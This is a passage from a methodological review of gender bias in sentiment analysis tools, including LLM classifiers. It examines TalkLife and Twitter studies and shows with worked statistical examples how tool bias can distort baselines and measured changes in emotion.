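Smirnov and colleagues used TalkLife, a social media platform for sharing emotional experiences, where users tag each post with a mood. They analysed 1,711,514 English posts written between 2011 and 2019 by 146,883 users who had stated their own gender. The team chose 16 of the 64 moods and grouped them into sadness, anger, fear, affection and happiness, and then into negative and positive sentiment.

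Before the main analysis, the team registered a plan that allowed for either result. Tools might do worse on women's posts because women appear less often in many training datasets, or on men's because women tend to express emotion more openly and men report more difficulty describing feelings. The plan covered nine tools: VADER, the NRC Emotion Lexicon, the 2022 version of LIWC, and six classifiers built on pretrained language models.

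The researchers converted every tool's output to positive, negative or neutral and counted two kinds of error. A valence error is calling a positive text negative, or a negative one positive. A salience error is calling an emotional text neutral. Their worked example shows that each rate leaves out the other kind of error:

valence error = opposite labels / (opposite labels + correct labels)

salience error = neutral labels / (neutral labels + correct labels)

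This has an odd consequence. Suppose women and men each write 100 posts tagged "Sad", and a tool labels them as follows.

| Writers | Negative (correct) | Neutral | Positive | Valence error | Salience error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 20 | 20 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Men | 50 | 30 | 20 | 28.6% | 37.5% |

The tool labels 20 posts positive in each group, but its valence error is higher for men because it labels fewer of their posts correctly. So a gap in valence errors can partly reflect a gap in salience errors. Salience errors can't fully explain the TalkLife results, though, because two of the nine tools never label a post neutral and also made more valence errors on men's posts.

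The next table shows how often the difference in valence errors was significant. The threshold was 0.001 for sentiment, and the team divided it by 5 for emotions and by 16 for mood tags because those involved more tests.

| Level of analysis | Comparisons | Higher error for men | Higher error for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (2 categories × 9 tools) | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Emotion (5 × 9) | 45 | 43 | 0 |
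| Mood tag (16 × 9) | 144 | 115 | 0 |

Salience errors showed a larger gap between men and women, though some tools could not make this type of error. The one apparent exception was the NRC lexicon, which seemed to label women's negative posts neutral slightly more often than men's, but the difference did not reach the threshold.

These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. All nine tools scored the same posts, so anything unusual about men's posts on TalkLife will affect every tool's results. The significance test also treats posts by the same person as independent. Users wrote 11.7 posts each on average, and if errors on the same person's posts correlate at 0.1, the design effect is about 2.1, so the effective sample size is less than half the number of posts. A few very active users would reduce it further. Still, with 1.7 million posts, a gap that appears in all 18 sentiment comparisons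 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap varied greatly by mood. On average, tools detected the tagged feeling 24 percent more often in women's posts than in men's for "Excited", but only 4 percent more often for "Annoyed". These figures are based on the team's bias attribution factor, which compares how often tools detect the same feeling in the two groups.

Smirnov and colleagues also tested nine general language models, and all nine made more errors of both kinds on men's posts than on women's. This analysis was exploratory because it wasn't in the registered plan. The researchers used small models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, so that they could run them on their own computers and protect users' privacy. They used a single short prompt that asked for a sentiment label and gave no information about the writer. They did not test the much larger commercial models, so the result may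 not apply to those.

### Human readers also make more errors on men's texts

If people are worse at recognising men's emotions than women's, classifiers trained on their labels could be too. Smirnov and colleagues looked for evidence of this in a dataset from *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (Troiano, Padó and Klinger, 2019). Troiano and colleagues had asked people in the UK and Ireland to complete sentences such as "I felt joy when ..." for one of seven emotions. They then removed the emotion word and asked five other people which emotion the writer had most likely felt. The English part of the dataset has 1,001 descriptions, 423 by men and 578 by women.

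The readers were wrong 27.8 percent of the time about men and 23.6 percent of the time about women. When Smirnov and colleagues used the majority answer for each description, the error rates fell to 23.4 percent for men and 18.2 percent for women.

Differences in which emotions men and women described can't explain this gap. Readers found shame much harder to recognise than joy, but the mix of men and women writing about each emotion was similar. Based on the published counts, if only the choice of emotion mattered, the error rate would be 24.9 percent for men's descriptions and 25.7 percent for women's, a small difference in the opposite direction.

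Chance is harder to rule out. Smirnov and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for the first comparison, but this treats the 5,005 answers as independent. Five people read each description, and if it is confusing, they will tend to get it wrong together. Troiano and colleagues list how many descriptions were recognised by one, two or more readers, and these counts give a design effect of about 2.8. Correcting for this raises the p-value to about 0.04, close to the 0.047 that Smirnov and colleagues report for the majority answers. So even if readers understood women and men equally well, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in 25 studies.

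The experiment also tested whether readers could identify specific emotions, rather than valence. Six of the seven emotions are unpleasant, and in many of the errors readers mistook one of these for another, such as shame for guilt. They recognised joy, the only pleasant one, in 709 of 715 answers. A tool that mistakes shame for guilt still gets the valence right, so these errors can't directly explain why tools label men's sad posts as positive.

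### Interviews and videos

In *Investigating gender and racial-ethnic biases in sentiment analysis of language*, Zhou and Srivastava (2024) applied common tools, including the NRC lexicon, to interviews with people in a multi-day simulated team competition. Women's scores had a higher average and varied more. Zhou and Srivastava treat this as measurement bias, but the women may have expressed more emotion.

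They also tested for predictive bias, where the same score goes with different outcomes for women and men, and found no evidence of it by gender. This is mildly reassuring for organisations that use the scores for prediction. It doesn't contradict the TalkLife results, because a score can predict an outcome equally well for both groups and still miss more of one group's feelings.

Licht (2026), in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, tested models that process video and sound as well as text. The models rated how intensely a speaker expressed emotion, so the study concerns arousal, not valence. One set of videos showed actors saying "Kids are talking by the door" or "Dogs are sitting by the door" with different emotions. The other showed speeches in the Canadian House of Commons. Licht measured each model's errors against human ratings and compared the average error for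 women with that for men.

Licht reports significant differences for nearly every model, but the test overstates their significance. It treats 120 random resamples of the videos as if they were 120 new observations, so using more resamples would make any difference look more significant without adding any data. The spread of the resamples already shows how uncertain the result is, so dividing the published t values by √120, or about 11, corrects the error. The table shows the results, with differences on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive difference means that the model rated women as more intense, relative to men, than human raters did. A corrected t is significant if it is above about 2 or below about −2.

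| Model | Actors: difference | Corrected t | Parliament: difference | Corrected t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Omni Thinking | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.011 | 0.7 | 0.034 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | 0.049 | 3.8 | −0.039 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.066 | 5.2 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Instruct | 0.080 | 6.0 | 0.024 | 1.5 |

Three of the five models clearly underrated the male actors more than the female ones. But the test videos showed only 12 actors, so one or two unusually restrained men could have a large effect. In the parliamentary speeches, the only significant difference goes the other way, but four of the five models lean towards rating women as more intense, which is weak evidence for the same pattern.

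Licht also raises a problem with using human ratings as the standard. Human raters scored the actresses about 0.055 higher than the actors, even after Licht allowed for the emotion, the intended intensity and the sentence. If the actresses did show stronger emotion, the human ratings are right, and Qwen 3 Omni Instruct adds an error of 0.080. If the raters instead perceived stronger emotion because they expected it from women, the model's scores contain the raters' bias as well as its own, and the total error is 0.135. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is true.

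### Why tools might make more errors on men's texts

Thelwall's explanation is that men write less explicitly about what they feel. Even a small difference in writing could produce a noticeable gap in error rates. Suppose 70 percent of women's sad posts and 60 percent of men's state the feeling openly. A tool with no neutral label gets all of these right and guesses on the rest, getting half of them wrong. Its error rate is 15 percent for women and 20 percent for men, a third higher, although it treats every sentence alike. A tool with a neutral label would probably apply it to many of the posts that don't state the feeling openly, which fits the larger gap in salience errors on TalkLife.

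Emotions are harder to recognise when information is missing from a text. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* found that emotion recognition was at least 50 percent better for the quarter of posts whose underlying event readers understood best than for the quarter they understood worst. This doesn't establish that men leave out more information than women. A more direct test would compare error rates for women's and men's posts of equal length and explicitness, which the study of TalkLife did not do.

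Annotator error may contribute, since readers seem to recognize emotions better in people like themselves. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race had a small but significant advantage, though the design doesn't isolate the effect of gender. If women labelled most of a dataset, its labels could therefore be less accurate for men's writing. The evidence from speech is mixed. *Detecting gender differences in perception of emotion in crowdsourced data* (2019) reports that female and male raters perceived emotion differently, but finds no significant difference in how they perceived female and male speakers.

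The hotel reviews are evidence against annotator error as the main cause, because their ratings came from the reviewers themselves. Unfamiliarity with how men write is also an unlikely cause, since even classifiers that Thelwall trained only on men's reviews did better on women's reviews than on other reviews by men. The classifiers tested on women's reviews did have a slight advantage, because they could be trained on the whole sample of men's reviews instead of nine tenths of it. The result suggests that men's reviews contain less for a classifier to learn from, or that men's ratings match what they write less closely.

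The same doubt about labels applies to the mood tags. A TalkLife tag describes the writer's mood, but the post may be about something else. Someone who feels lonely might write "Anyone watching the match tonight?" and tag it "Lonely". Labeling this text neutral is correct, but it counts as an error in the study. If men write such posts more often, the measured error rate for men will be higher even if the tool detects the emotion expressed in men's and women's text equally well.

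Joking tags could also make a tool seem less accurate for men than for women. Suppose a tool labels every post positive or negative and is right 80 percent of the time for both men and women. Women's tags are all sincere, but 10 percent of men's posts have a tag that is the opposite of what the writer means. The tool then matches men's tags only 74 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so its measured error is 26 percent for men and 20 percent for women, although its true error is 20 percent for both.

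"Furious" had one of the largest gender gaps and "Angry" one of the smallest, although both describe anger. If men expressed anger less clearly, the two gaps should be similar. Men may use "Furious" more loosely than women do, or people may express fury in ways that tools misread, such as sarcasm. Tagging habits can't explain why readers made more errors on men's writing in the experiment by Troiano and colleagues, because the writers didn't choose their emotion, but that gap is only barely significant.

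Men who join TalkLife, a platform for sharing emotions, are probably more willing than most men to write about their feelings, so the gap might be larger elsewhere. It could also be smaller on ordinary platforms if people there write mostly about subjects such as hotels, where men have less reason to hold back. The TripAdvisor results make it unlikely that the whole pattern is peculiar to TalkLife, but the two studies use different measures, so they don't show where the gap is wider. The TalkLife comparisons also don't adjust for age. If the men on the platform were older or younger than the women, some of the apparent gender gap could come from generational differences in how people write.

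## When bias distorts a baseline and when it distorts a change

Many studies compare each group's valence before and after some event, rather than comparing women's average valence with men's. This approach relies on the tool making the same mistakes at both times, so that subtraction removes them. It removes some kinds of bias completely but not others, such as unequal detection of women's and men's emotions.

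### Tweets before and after "I feel"

Fan, Varamesh and colleagues (2018) relied on this reasoning in *Does putting your emotions into words make you feel better?* They studied how an emotion changes, minute by minute, before and after a person names it, an act psychologists call affect labelling. They searched the timelines of 665,081 Twitter users for tweets that said "I feel", "I am feeling" or "I'm feeling" followed by one of ten plain adjectives, such as "happy", "great", "sad" or "awful", and found 42,627 positive statements and 67,316 negative ones. They used VADER to score each person's other tweets from six hours before the statement to six hours after it, and averaged the scores across people.

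The average score was usually a little above 0.1. The curves Fan and colleagues fitted to the data rise by about 0.04 just before a positive statement and drop by about 0.02 just before a negative one. Women's averages were 0.02 to 0.10 higher than men's before and after both kinds of statement. The gap between women and men was therefore at least as large as the drop before a negative statement, and perhaps more than twice the rise before a positive one.

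Fan and colleagues warn that gender bias in sentiment tools and lexicons may partly explain these baselines, but they add that "this bias would not affect the pattern of relative changes" in their data. As evidence of bias, they cite word ratings by Warriner and colleagues, in which women's and men's averages hardly differed, rather than a test of VADER. The warning is a sensible precaution, but the cited work provides little evidence of how large the bias is.

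The warning comes from the July 2018 preprint of a paper that appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* that December under a new title, "The minute-scale dynamics of online emotions reveal the effects of affect labeling". Accounts of the published version focus on the changes. Jarrett (2019), in *Twitter study confirms the power of "affect labelling"*, reports that naming an emotion may have calmed women more than men, especially when the emotion was negative. One of the researchers writes in *Measuring the effect of expressing your feelings on social media* that women and men "seemed to benefit in different ways". A news item from CNetS, the Indiana University center where some of the team worked, quotes a similar statement. None of the three mentions the baselines or bias in the tool. The gender finding that reached the public therefore depends on the assumption that the tool's bias does not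 distort measured changes.

The baseline gap is also uncertain because Twitter doesn't reliably record gender. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on the tweets of 1,744 people whose gender they had checked, and it was right 86.4 percent of the time. They excluded anyone it couldn't classify with confidence, and they argue that the remaining mistakes would make any gender difference look smaller. Random mistakes would do that, but these may not be random, because the classifier's results and VADER's sentiment scores both depend on the words people used.

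Suppose that 100 women and 100 men each include 50 cheerful writers, whose tweets average 0.20, and 50 plain writers, whose tweets average 0.10. The classifier mislabels 13 of the plain women as men and 13 of the cheerful men as women, so its accuracy is 87 percent. The group labeled women now averages 0.163 and the group labeled men 0.137, a gap of 0.026, even though the actual women and men don't differ. This is a worst case because every error shifts the gap in the same direction, but the gap reaches the lower end of the range that Fan and colleagues report.

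### Shifts and scales

A simple model shows which comparisons a biased tool spoils. Suppose that the average score for a group is

score = a + b × true valence

where a and b can differ between women and men. A difference in a is a constant shift: the tool adds the same amount to every score of one group. A difference in b is a scale difference: the tool responds more strongly to one group's emotions. If a group's true valence goes from V₀ at baseline to V₁ during an event, then

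within-group change = (a + b × V₁) − (a + b × V₀) = b × (V₁ − V₀)

The a term drops out, leaving b. In the next table, the true valence of both women and men rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The tool scores men correctly, and the other rows show how it might score women. Proportional change is the later level divided by the earlier one, minus one.

| Scores | Baseline | During the event | Within-group change | Proportional change |
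|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, scored correctly | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 200% |
| Women, shift of 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.350 | 0.200 | 133% |
| Women, scale of 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 200% |
| Women, both | 0.175 | 0.425 | 0.250 | 143% |

Subtracting the baseline corrects only a constant shift, and dividing by it corrects only a pure scale difference, so neither method works if the tool has both faults. Fan and colleagues work with differences in valence, so by "relative changes" they presumably mean changes relative to a baseline rather than proportional changes. Their claim is then correct for a constant shift but incorrect for a scale difference.

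*Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence* (van de Vijver, 1998) uses temperature to illustrate a constant shift. The Celsius and Kelvin scales have the same unit but start 273 degrees apart. When a room warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the increase is 10 degrees on either scale, but it is 100 percent in Celsius and 3.5 percent in Kelvin.

The same example shows why changes in valence shouldn't be measured proportionally, even with an unbiased tool. VADER's zero is only the point where positive and negative words balance. A group that goes from 0.01 to 0.05 has risen by 400 percent, and a group that starts below zero has no meaningful percentage change. Proportional change makes more sense for the share of posts that express an emotion, where zero means that no posts express it.

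A scale difference can distort the size of a change, but it can't create one, because b times zero is zero, and it can't turn a rise into a fall as long as b is positive. If a study finds that women's valence rose after some event, neither kind of bias undermines that finding, provided a and b stayed the same. The claim that women's valence rose *more* than men's also requires b to be equal for both groups, but unequal b can explain the whole gap only if the scales differ by the same ratio as the measured changes. If women's measured rise is double men's, a tool that responds 10 percent more strongly to women explains very little of the difference.

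A scale difference also affects baselines. If the true baseline is 0.10 for everyone, a tool that responds 20 percent more strongly to women than to men produces a gap of 0.02. To produce a gap of 0.10, the top of the range in the Twitter study, it would have to respond twice as strongly to women as to men. A bias that large would be hard to overlook, so if bias accounts for most of a gap near 0.10, most of the bias is probably a shift.

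Standardising each person's scores removes both a and b. This means subtracting the person's own average and dividing by their own standard deviation. A person with scores of a + b × V has an average of a + b × (average of V) and a standard deviation of b × (standard deviation of V), so

standardised score = (V − average of V) / standard deviation of V

and the tool's bias has disappeared. Fan and colleagues did this calculation for every user, to see whether the pattern held for most people or only for a few. They didn't report the results separately for women and men, which would have been a direct check on their claim.

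Their version would first have needed a small change, replacing each person's most extreme standardised score in the period around the statement with their average score. Unlike the average, the most extreme score tends to grow with the number of tweets. If the scores are normally distributed noise, the highest of three averages 0.85 and the highest of five averages 1.16. The median peak for positive statements was 1.10, so chance could account for much of it. If women posted more often during that period, their peaks would look higher for that reason alone.

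The half-life of an emotion also doesn't depend on a or b. Fan and colleagues define it as the time the average takes to fall halfway from its peak to its ordinary level. They found half-lives of 11 minutes for positive emotions and 5 minutes for negative ones. Adding a constant to a curve, or stretching it vertically, doesn't change when it reaches the halfway point.

### Measurement invariance

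Psychologists who compare questionnaires across countries have studied this problem for decades. They ask whether a test has measurement invariance, meaning that it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, write a person's answer to a question as

answer = ν + λ × trait + error

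which is the shift-and-scale model with other letters. The intercept ν corresponds to a and the loading λ to b. If λ is equal across groups, the test has metric invariance, and a one-unit increase in the trait means the same in each. If ν is equal too, it has scalar invariance, and researchers can also compare averages. In these terms, comparing women's changes with men's requires metric invariance, and comparing their baselines requires scalar invariance.

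Scalar invariance is hard to achieve. Zercher and colleagues tested three survey questions about universalism, a value that covers equality, tolerance and care for nature. They used 173,071 answers from 90 groups, one for each of 15 European countries in each of six survey rounds. The traditional test, which requires exactly equal parameters, justified comparing the averages of only 37 groups. A newer test that tolerates small differences raised this to 73. Earlier research on the same survey had found scalar invariance over time within countries, but only metric invariance across most countries. Fan and colleagues assume much the same about VADER, namely that each gender's scores are comparable with its own earlier scores, and that the two genders' changes are comparable even if their levels aren't.

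Some evidence from psychometrics supports that assumption. Van de Vijver calls a bias uniform if it is the same at every level of the trait and nonuniform if it varies with the level, and reports that uniform bias is much more common in test questions. Uniform bias shifts only the starting point of the scale, while nonuniform bias also changes its unit. But people taking a questionnaire all answer the same questions, whereas a sentiment tool scores whatever words they choose. If one group states its feelings less openly, the tool's scores will change less when that group's emotions change. There is therefore no particular reason to expect uniform bias to be as dominant in sentiment tools as it is in test questions.

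*Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He and van de Vijver, 2012) uses distances in kilometres and miles as an example of scales with the same unit but different starting points. But both scales start at zero and differ only in their unit, so the example fits the opposite case. A trip that doubles in length doubles on either scale, but the increase is a larger number in kilometres. A researcher who confused the two cases would subtract when only division helps.

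The psychometric tests also need several questions that measure the same trait, because they can detect bias in one question only by comparing it with the others. A study with one VADER score per tweet can't separate a and b from real valence this way, so it needs outside information about what the writers felt.

### VADER bends the scale

The model so far assumes that the score rises linearly with the sum of the word ratings. VADER, the program by Hutto and colleagues, compresses that sum nonlinearly, so a constant bias in the sum doesn't shift the score by a constant amount.

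Suppose that every tweet by a woman contains a word rated 0.5, like "mother" in the earlier example, and that a happy event raises the rest of the sum from 0 to 4 for both genders. Men's score rises by 0.718, while women's rises by 0.630, from 0.128 to 0.758. If an unhappy event instead lowers the rest of the sum from 0 to -4, women's score falls by more than men's.

| Change in the sum of the other words | Men's change in score | Women's change in score |
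|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 4 | +0.718 | +0.630 |
| From 0 to −4 | −0.718 | −0.799 |

The same word makes women seem to respond 12 percent less to good events and 11 percent more to bad ones. These differences could easily be mistaken for a finding about women's psychology.

The distortion is smaller when the bias is a more realistic size. A gap of 0.128 between neutral tweets is larger than any baseline gap that Fan and colleagues found. Adding 0.2 to the sum instead gives a gap of 0.052, near the middle of their range. Women's scores then rise by 0.684 and fall by 0.752, each about 5 percent different from the change for men. For mild emotions the distortion nearly vanishes, because the curve is almost straight near zero.

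Sorting scores into categories can do more harm. Under the usual cutoff of 0.05, a neutral tweet counts as positive if bias adds 0.2 to its sum. Suppose this happens to some women's tweets but not to men's. When a happy event adds a positive word, a man's neutral tweet becomes positive, but a woman's tweet that was already over the cutoff stays positive. If the event adds a positive word to 50 of every 100 tweets by each gender, and 20 of the women's 50 were already over the cutoff, the share of positive tweets rises by 50 points for men and 30 for women. So a study that counts positive posts can't assume that a constant shift cancels.

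Psychologists call the general problem a removable interaction. An interaction is a difference between two differences, such as women's change minus men's. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, explain that stretching or squeezing a scale, without changing the order of its values, can make many interactions appear or disappear. One of their examples is a 100-kilometre drive. Going at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while going at 70 instead of 60 saves about 14. The increase in speed is the same in both cases, but the time saved is very different, and both speed and time are valid scales.

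Only interactions that cross over, for example when one group's valence rises and the other's falls, can't be removed by rescaling the scores. If both groups rise and women stay above men throughout, as they did in the Twitter study, some rescaling would make the two rises equal. The difference can still be real, but it depends on VADER's scale being the right one for emotion, and VADER's formula compresses scores to keep them between −1 and 1. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* raises the same concern about scales with a floor and a ceiling. Wagenmakers and colleagues reviewed textbooks and journal articles, questioned students and faculty, and concluded that experimental psychologists were mostly unaware of the problem.

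Economists face this problem of scale when they compare a group that a new policy affects with one that it doesn't. They usually assume that, without the policy, the two groups' averages would have changed equally. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) proves that this can hold on every scale that preserves the order of values only if the groups' whole distributions, not just their averages, change in the same way. In practice, this means that the two groups have the same distribution at each time, that neither group's distribution changes, or that the population is a mixture of people who fit the first condition and people who fit the second. Women's and men's posts around an emotional event are unlikely to meet any of these conditions, so equal changes in their VADER scores would generally be unequal on some other reasonable scale.

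Researchers could use this result to test their own data by adding the change in men's distribution of scores to women's distribution before the event. Suppose 60 percent of men's posts are neutral before a match and 25 percent after it, while only 30 percent of women's posts are neutral before. Equal changes would leave women with −5 percent neutral posts, which is impossible. So whatever women posted after the match, their changes and men's can't be equal on every scale, and the researcher has to justify the scale she chose. Roth and Sant'Anna found such values in data on wages in the United States between 2007 and 2015. They also warn that passing the test doesn't prove that the scale is harmless.

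### When the words change during an event

Subtraction removes a only if a is the same at both times. If it goes from a₀ to a₁ while b stays the same, then

within-group change = b × (V₁ − V₀) + (a₁ − a₀)

and any change in the shift becomes part of the measured change in emotion. This is likely when an event changes what people write about. Suppose again that a tool adds 0.10 to every post that mentions a woman. On an ordinary day, 40 percent of women's posts and 20 percent of men's do so. On Mother's Day the shares rise to 70 and 35 percent. The tool's contribution goes from 0.04 to 0.07 for women and from 0.02 to 0.035 for men. Women seem to cheer up by 0.03 and men by 0.015, even if the day leaves everyone's mood exactly as it was.

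Errors of this size would hardly matter in a study that found changes of 0.3, but they would matter a great deal for the rise of 0.04 that Fan and colleagues found. Their study is partly protected because its participants named their feelings at different times and for different reasons, so no single topic dominated. But tweets in the minutes before "I feel happy" may well be about different things from tweets six hours earlier, and the topics may differ between women and men.

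The scale can also change during an event. The gap in detection that Smirnov and colleagues found on TalkLife depends on the mood, so an event that replaces one mood with another changes the bias.

### The bias attribution factor

Smirnov and colleagues start from a common kind of study, which counts the posts that express some emotion and reports the proportional change. Suppose the same share f of women's and men's posts expresses sadness. The tool misses a share e of women's sad posts and a larger share, e + Δ, of men's. The measured shares are f × (1 − e) for women and f × (1 − e − Δ) for men. Dividing one by the other and subtracting 1 gives the bias attribution factor:

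k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

The f cancels, so the factor doesn't depend on how common sadness is. If a tool detects 60 percent of women's sad posts and 55 percent of men's, k is 60/55 − 1, or 9.1 percent, so women will appear 9.1 percent sadder than men when both are equally sad.

In the TalkLife data, the factor reached about 50 percent and exceeded 10 percent in 48 percent of the combinations of tool and mood tag. The averages across tools differed widely between moods.

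| Mood tag | Average factor | Mood tag | Average factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 23.7% | Happy | 9.7% |
| Furious | 16.6% | Afraid | 9.1% |
| Lonely | 15.5% | Sad | 8.6% |
| Supportive | 13.8% | Stressed | 8.5% |
| Caring | 13.3% | Loving | 7.4% |
| Anxious | 12.4% | Angry | 5.3% |
| Nervous | 12.1% | Frustrated | 4.1% |
| Worried | 11.7% | Annoyed | 3.8% |

Suppose that 20 percent of women's posts and 20 percent of men's are annoyed before a political scandal, and that the same shares are furious during it. A tool with these average factors detects 60 percent of men's angry posts, whether annoyed or furious, so it labels 12.0 percent of men's posts angry at both times. For women, the measured share rises from 12.5 to 14.0 percent. A researcher would report that anger rose by 12 percent among women and not at all among men. In fact, the share of angry posts was the same for both genders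 and stayed constant, while the anger in those posts became more intense for both.

Unequal detection is a scale difference. If a tool gives a post of true valence x the right score when it detects the feeling, 0 when it calls the post neutral and −x when it reverses the feeling, then

average score = (share detected − share reversed) × x

so the expression in brackets is b. In the earlier example of 100 sad posts by each gender, the tool labelled 60 of the women's posts and 50 of the men's correctly and reversed 20 of each, so the scales are 0.40 and 0.30. The tool detects sadness a fifth more often in women's posts, but the sadness it measures in their average valence is a third stronger, because reversed posts cancel correct ones. The bias attribution factor can therefore understate the problem for studies that average valence instead of counting posts.

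Subtraction doesn't remove this kind of bias, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence Fan and colleagues cite for a shift. The bias does cancel in each gender's proportional change. If sadness rises from 10 to 15 percent of posts in both groups, the tool that detects 60 percent of women's sad posts and 55 percent of men's measures a rise from 6 to 9 percent for women and from 5.5 to 8.25 percent for men. Both measured rates rise by half, but women's rises by 3 percentage points and men's by 2.75.

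The formula leaves out posts that the tool calls sad when they aren't. If the tool makes this mistake on 5 percent of each gender's posts that aren't sad, women's measured share rises from 10.5 to 13.25 percent and men's from 10 to 12.5 percent. The increases, 26 percent for women and 25 percent for men, are still nearly alike, but both are only about half the true size. False detections add a roughly constant amount to the measured share, which distorts proportional changes, as in the Celsius example.

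### A changing mix of women and men

The bias attribution factor compares a sample made up entirely of women with one made up entirely of men. Real samples usually change far less. If w is the share of women among the people posting, the tool's overall detection rate with the figures above is

w × 60% + (1 − w) × 55%

If an event raises women's share from 40 to 60 percent, the rate goes from 57 to 58 percent, so measured sadness rises by 1.8 percent rather than 9.1. The false change is roughly the factor (9.1 percent) multiplied by the change in women's share (0.2).

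Smirnov and colleagues suggest that changes in how active women and men are online might explain commonly measured changes in emotion. They compare the size of the gender bias with some results from earlier research, in which anxiety rose by 20 percent in Spain after the election of a prime minister, sadness by 40 percent in the United States after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and anger by 80 percent in Germany after the shootings in Hanau. This comparison overstates the threat that the bias poses to such studies. With a bias of 50 percent, the most extreme they found, a tool might detect 60 percent of women's sad posts and 40 percent of men's. If women's share of posts then rose from 40 to 60 percent, measured sadness would rise by 8.3 percent. Even if every man stopped posting, it would rise by 25 percent, well short of the 40 percent after Bryant's death.

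When the mix of women and men changes, real differences between them can distort a measured change more than the tool's bias does. Suppose 30 percent of women's posts and 20 percent of men's are sad, and nobody's mood changes. If women's share of posts rises from 40 to 60 percent, the true share of sad posts rises from 24 to 26 percent, an increase of 8.3 percent that even a perfect tool would measure. A tool that detects 60 percent of women's sad posts and 55 percent of men's would measure an increase of 10.1 percent. Most of the error comes from combining the two groups, and analysing them separately removes it.

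The Twitter data contain a small example. Among users whose gender the classifier inferred, women wrote 54 percent of the positive timelines and 64 percent of the negative ones. Fan and colleagues observe that people who made positive statements had a slightly higher baseline, by roughly 0.01 on average. But women had higher scores, so their larger share of the negative group raised its average by about 0.006, assuming a gender gap of 0.06, the middle of the reported range. With the same mix of women and men in both groups, the difference would have been nearer 0.017.

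Even when the genders are analysed separately, the mix of people tweeting can change within each one. Fan and colleagues averaged the tweets posted in each time window, and there were about ten times as many tweets close to the "I feel" statement as at the lowest point. Some people tweeted all day, and others only around the time of their statement. If the people who tweeted only around that time ordinarily write more cheerful tweets, the average will rise as the statement approaches even if no individual's mood changes. The study's comparison sample matched the time of day and the day of the week, but not the individual people. Subtracting each person's own baseline before averaging would correct for this, as long as people have tweets in both periods.

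### Which pattern fits the curves?

If women and men felt and expressed the same emotions, each kind of bias would affect the gap between their curves differently. The table assumes that women have the higher baseline, as in the Twitter study. The last two rows show Fan and colleagues' results, one from looking at the curves and one from straight lines they fitted to the gap.

| | Gap before a positive statement | Gap before a negative statement |
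|---|---|---|
| Constant shift in the final score | stays the same | stays the same |
| Stronger response to women's emotions | widens | narrows |
| Constant shift in VADER's sum | narrows | narrows |
| Reported, from looking at the curves | narrows | may narrow |
| Reported, from the fitted lines | widens | stays the same |

The two descriptions of the curves conflict. By eye, men had the more pronounced positive response, which means that women's lead shrank. According to the fitted lines, women's valence rose faster than men's before a positive statement. Both could be true if the lines mainly reflect a slow drift over several hours and the visual impression comes from the short peak. But a reader trying to diagnose the bias from these curves would reach different conclusions depending on which description they used.

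The expected biases are also too small to see. The bias attribution factor is about 10 percent for "Happy" and 9 percent for "Sad". A scale difference of that size would widen the gap by 0.004 for a rise of 0.04 and narrow it by 0.002 for a drop of 0.02. VADER's squeeze, with an extra 0.2 in women's sums, would change the gap by about 0.002 at most. The ordinary level of the positive curve for both genders combined has a 95 percent interval from 0.107 to 0.136, almost 0.03 wide, so even a bias several times larger than expected could be undetectable. If the gap did change visibly, the cause was probably something other than a fixed bias in the tool, such as a real difference between women and men or a change in what they wrote about.

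The results after the statement point the same way. According to the fitted lines, women's positive valence rose faster than men's and then fell less. Fixed values of a and b can't produce this pattern if both groups have the same emotions, because a tool that exaggerates women's rise must exaggerate their fall by the same proportion. The lines also jump at the moment of the statement, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that women and men diverge there. But they had found that positive emotion follows curves, building up about three times as fast as it fades. Straight lines fitted separately to the two sides of such a peak can leave a gap even when the curves meet.

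The preprint by Fan and colleagues gives conflicting accounts of negative emotions. From looking at the curves, they say that women recovered faster than men. From the fitted lines, they say that women seemed to recover more slowly, but that the result is too uncertain for firm conclusions. Jarrett passed on the suggestion that naming a negative feeling calms women more, which fits only the first account. Jarrett also points out that the study didn't compare these emotions with ones that people didn't name, so it can't show that naming calmed either gender.

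The most reassuring gender comparison in the preprint is of durations rather than the size of changes in valence. One of its methods for finding when valence departs from normal gives 94 minutes for women's positive emotions and 97 for men's, and 48 minutes for women's negative emotions and 40 for men's. A constant shift in scores doesn't affect these durations if each group has its own baseline, and a difference in scale affects them only slightly. On the fitted curve for negative emotions, a tool that responded 20 percent more strongly to women would detect the drop less than 4 minutes earlier.

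The other method finds 40 minutes of negative emotion for women and 10 for men, but it counts only the ten-minute windows in which the average clearly differs from chance. There were 23,091 negative timelines by women and 13,118 by men, so if their tweets vary equally, the uncertainty around men's average is about a third larger. A drop of the same size would then become detectable later for men, so some of the 30-minute difference may be due to their smaller sample.

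## Correcting for gender bias in a study

Researchers can correct for gender bias in the tool or in the analysis of its scores. Changing the tool mostly helps with bias that depends on the gender mentioned in a text. When a tool detects women's and men's emotions unequally well, researchers usually need to correct for this in the analysis, which requires labeling some of the posts by hand.

### Hiding or balancing gendered words

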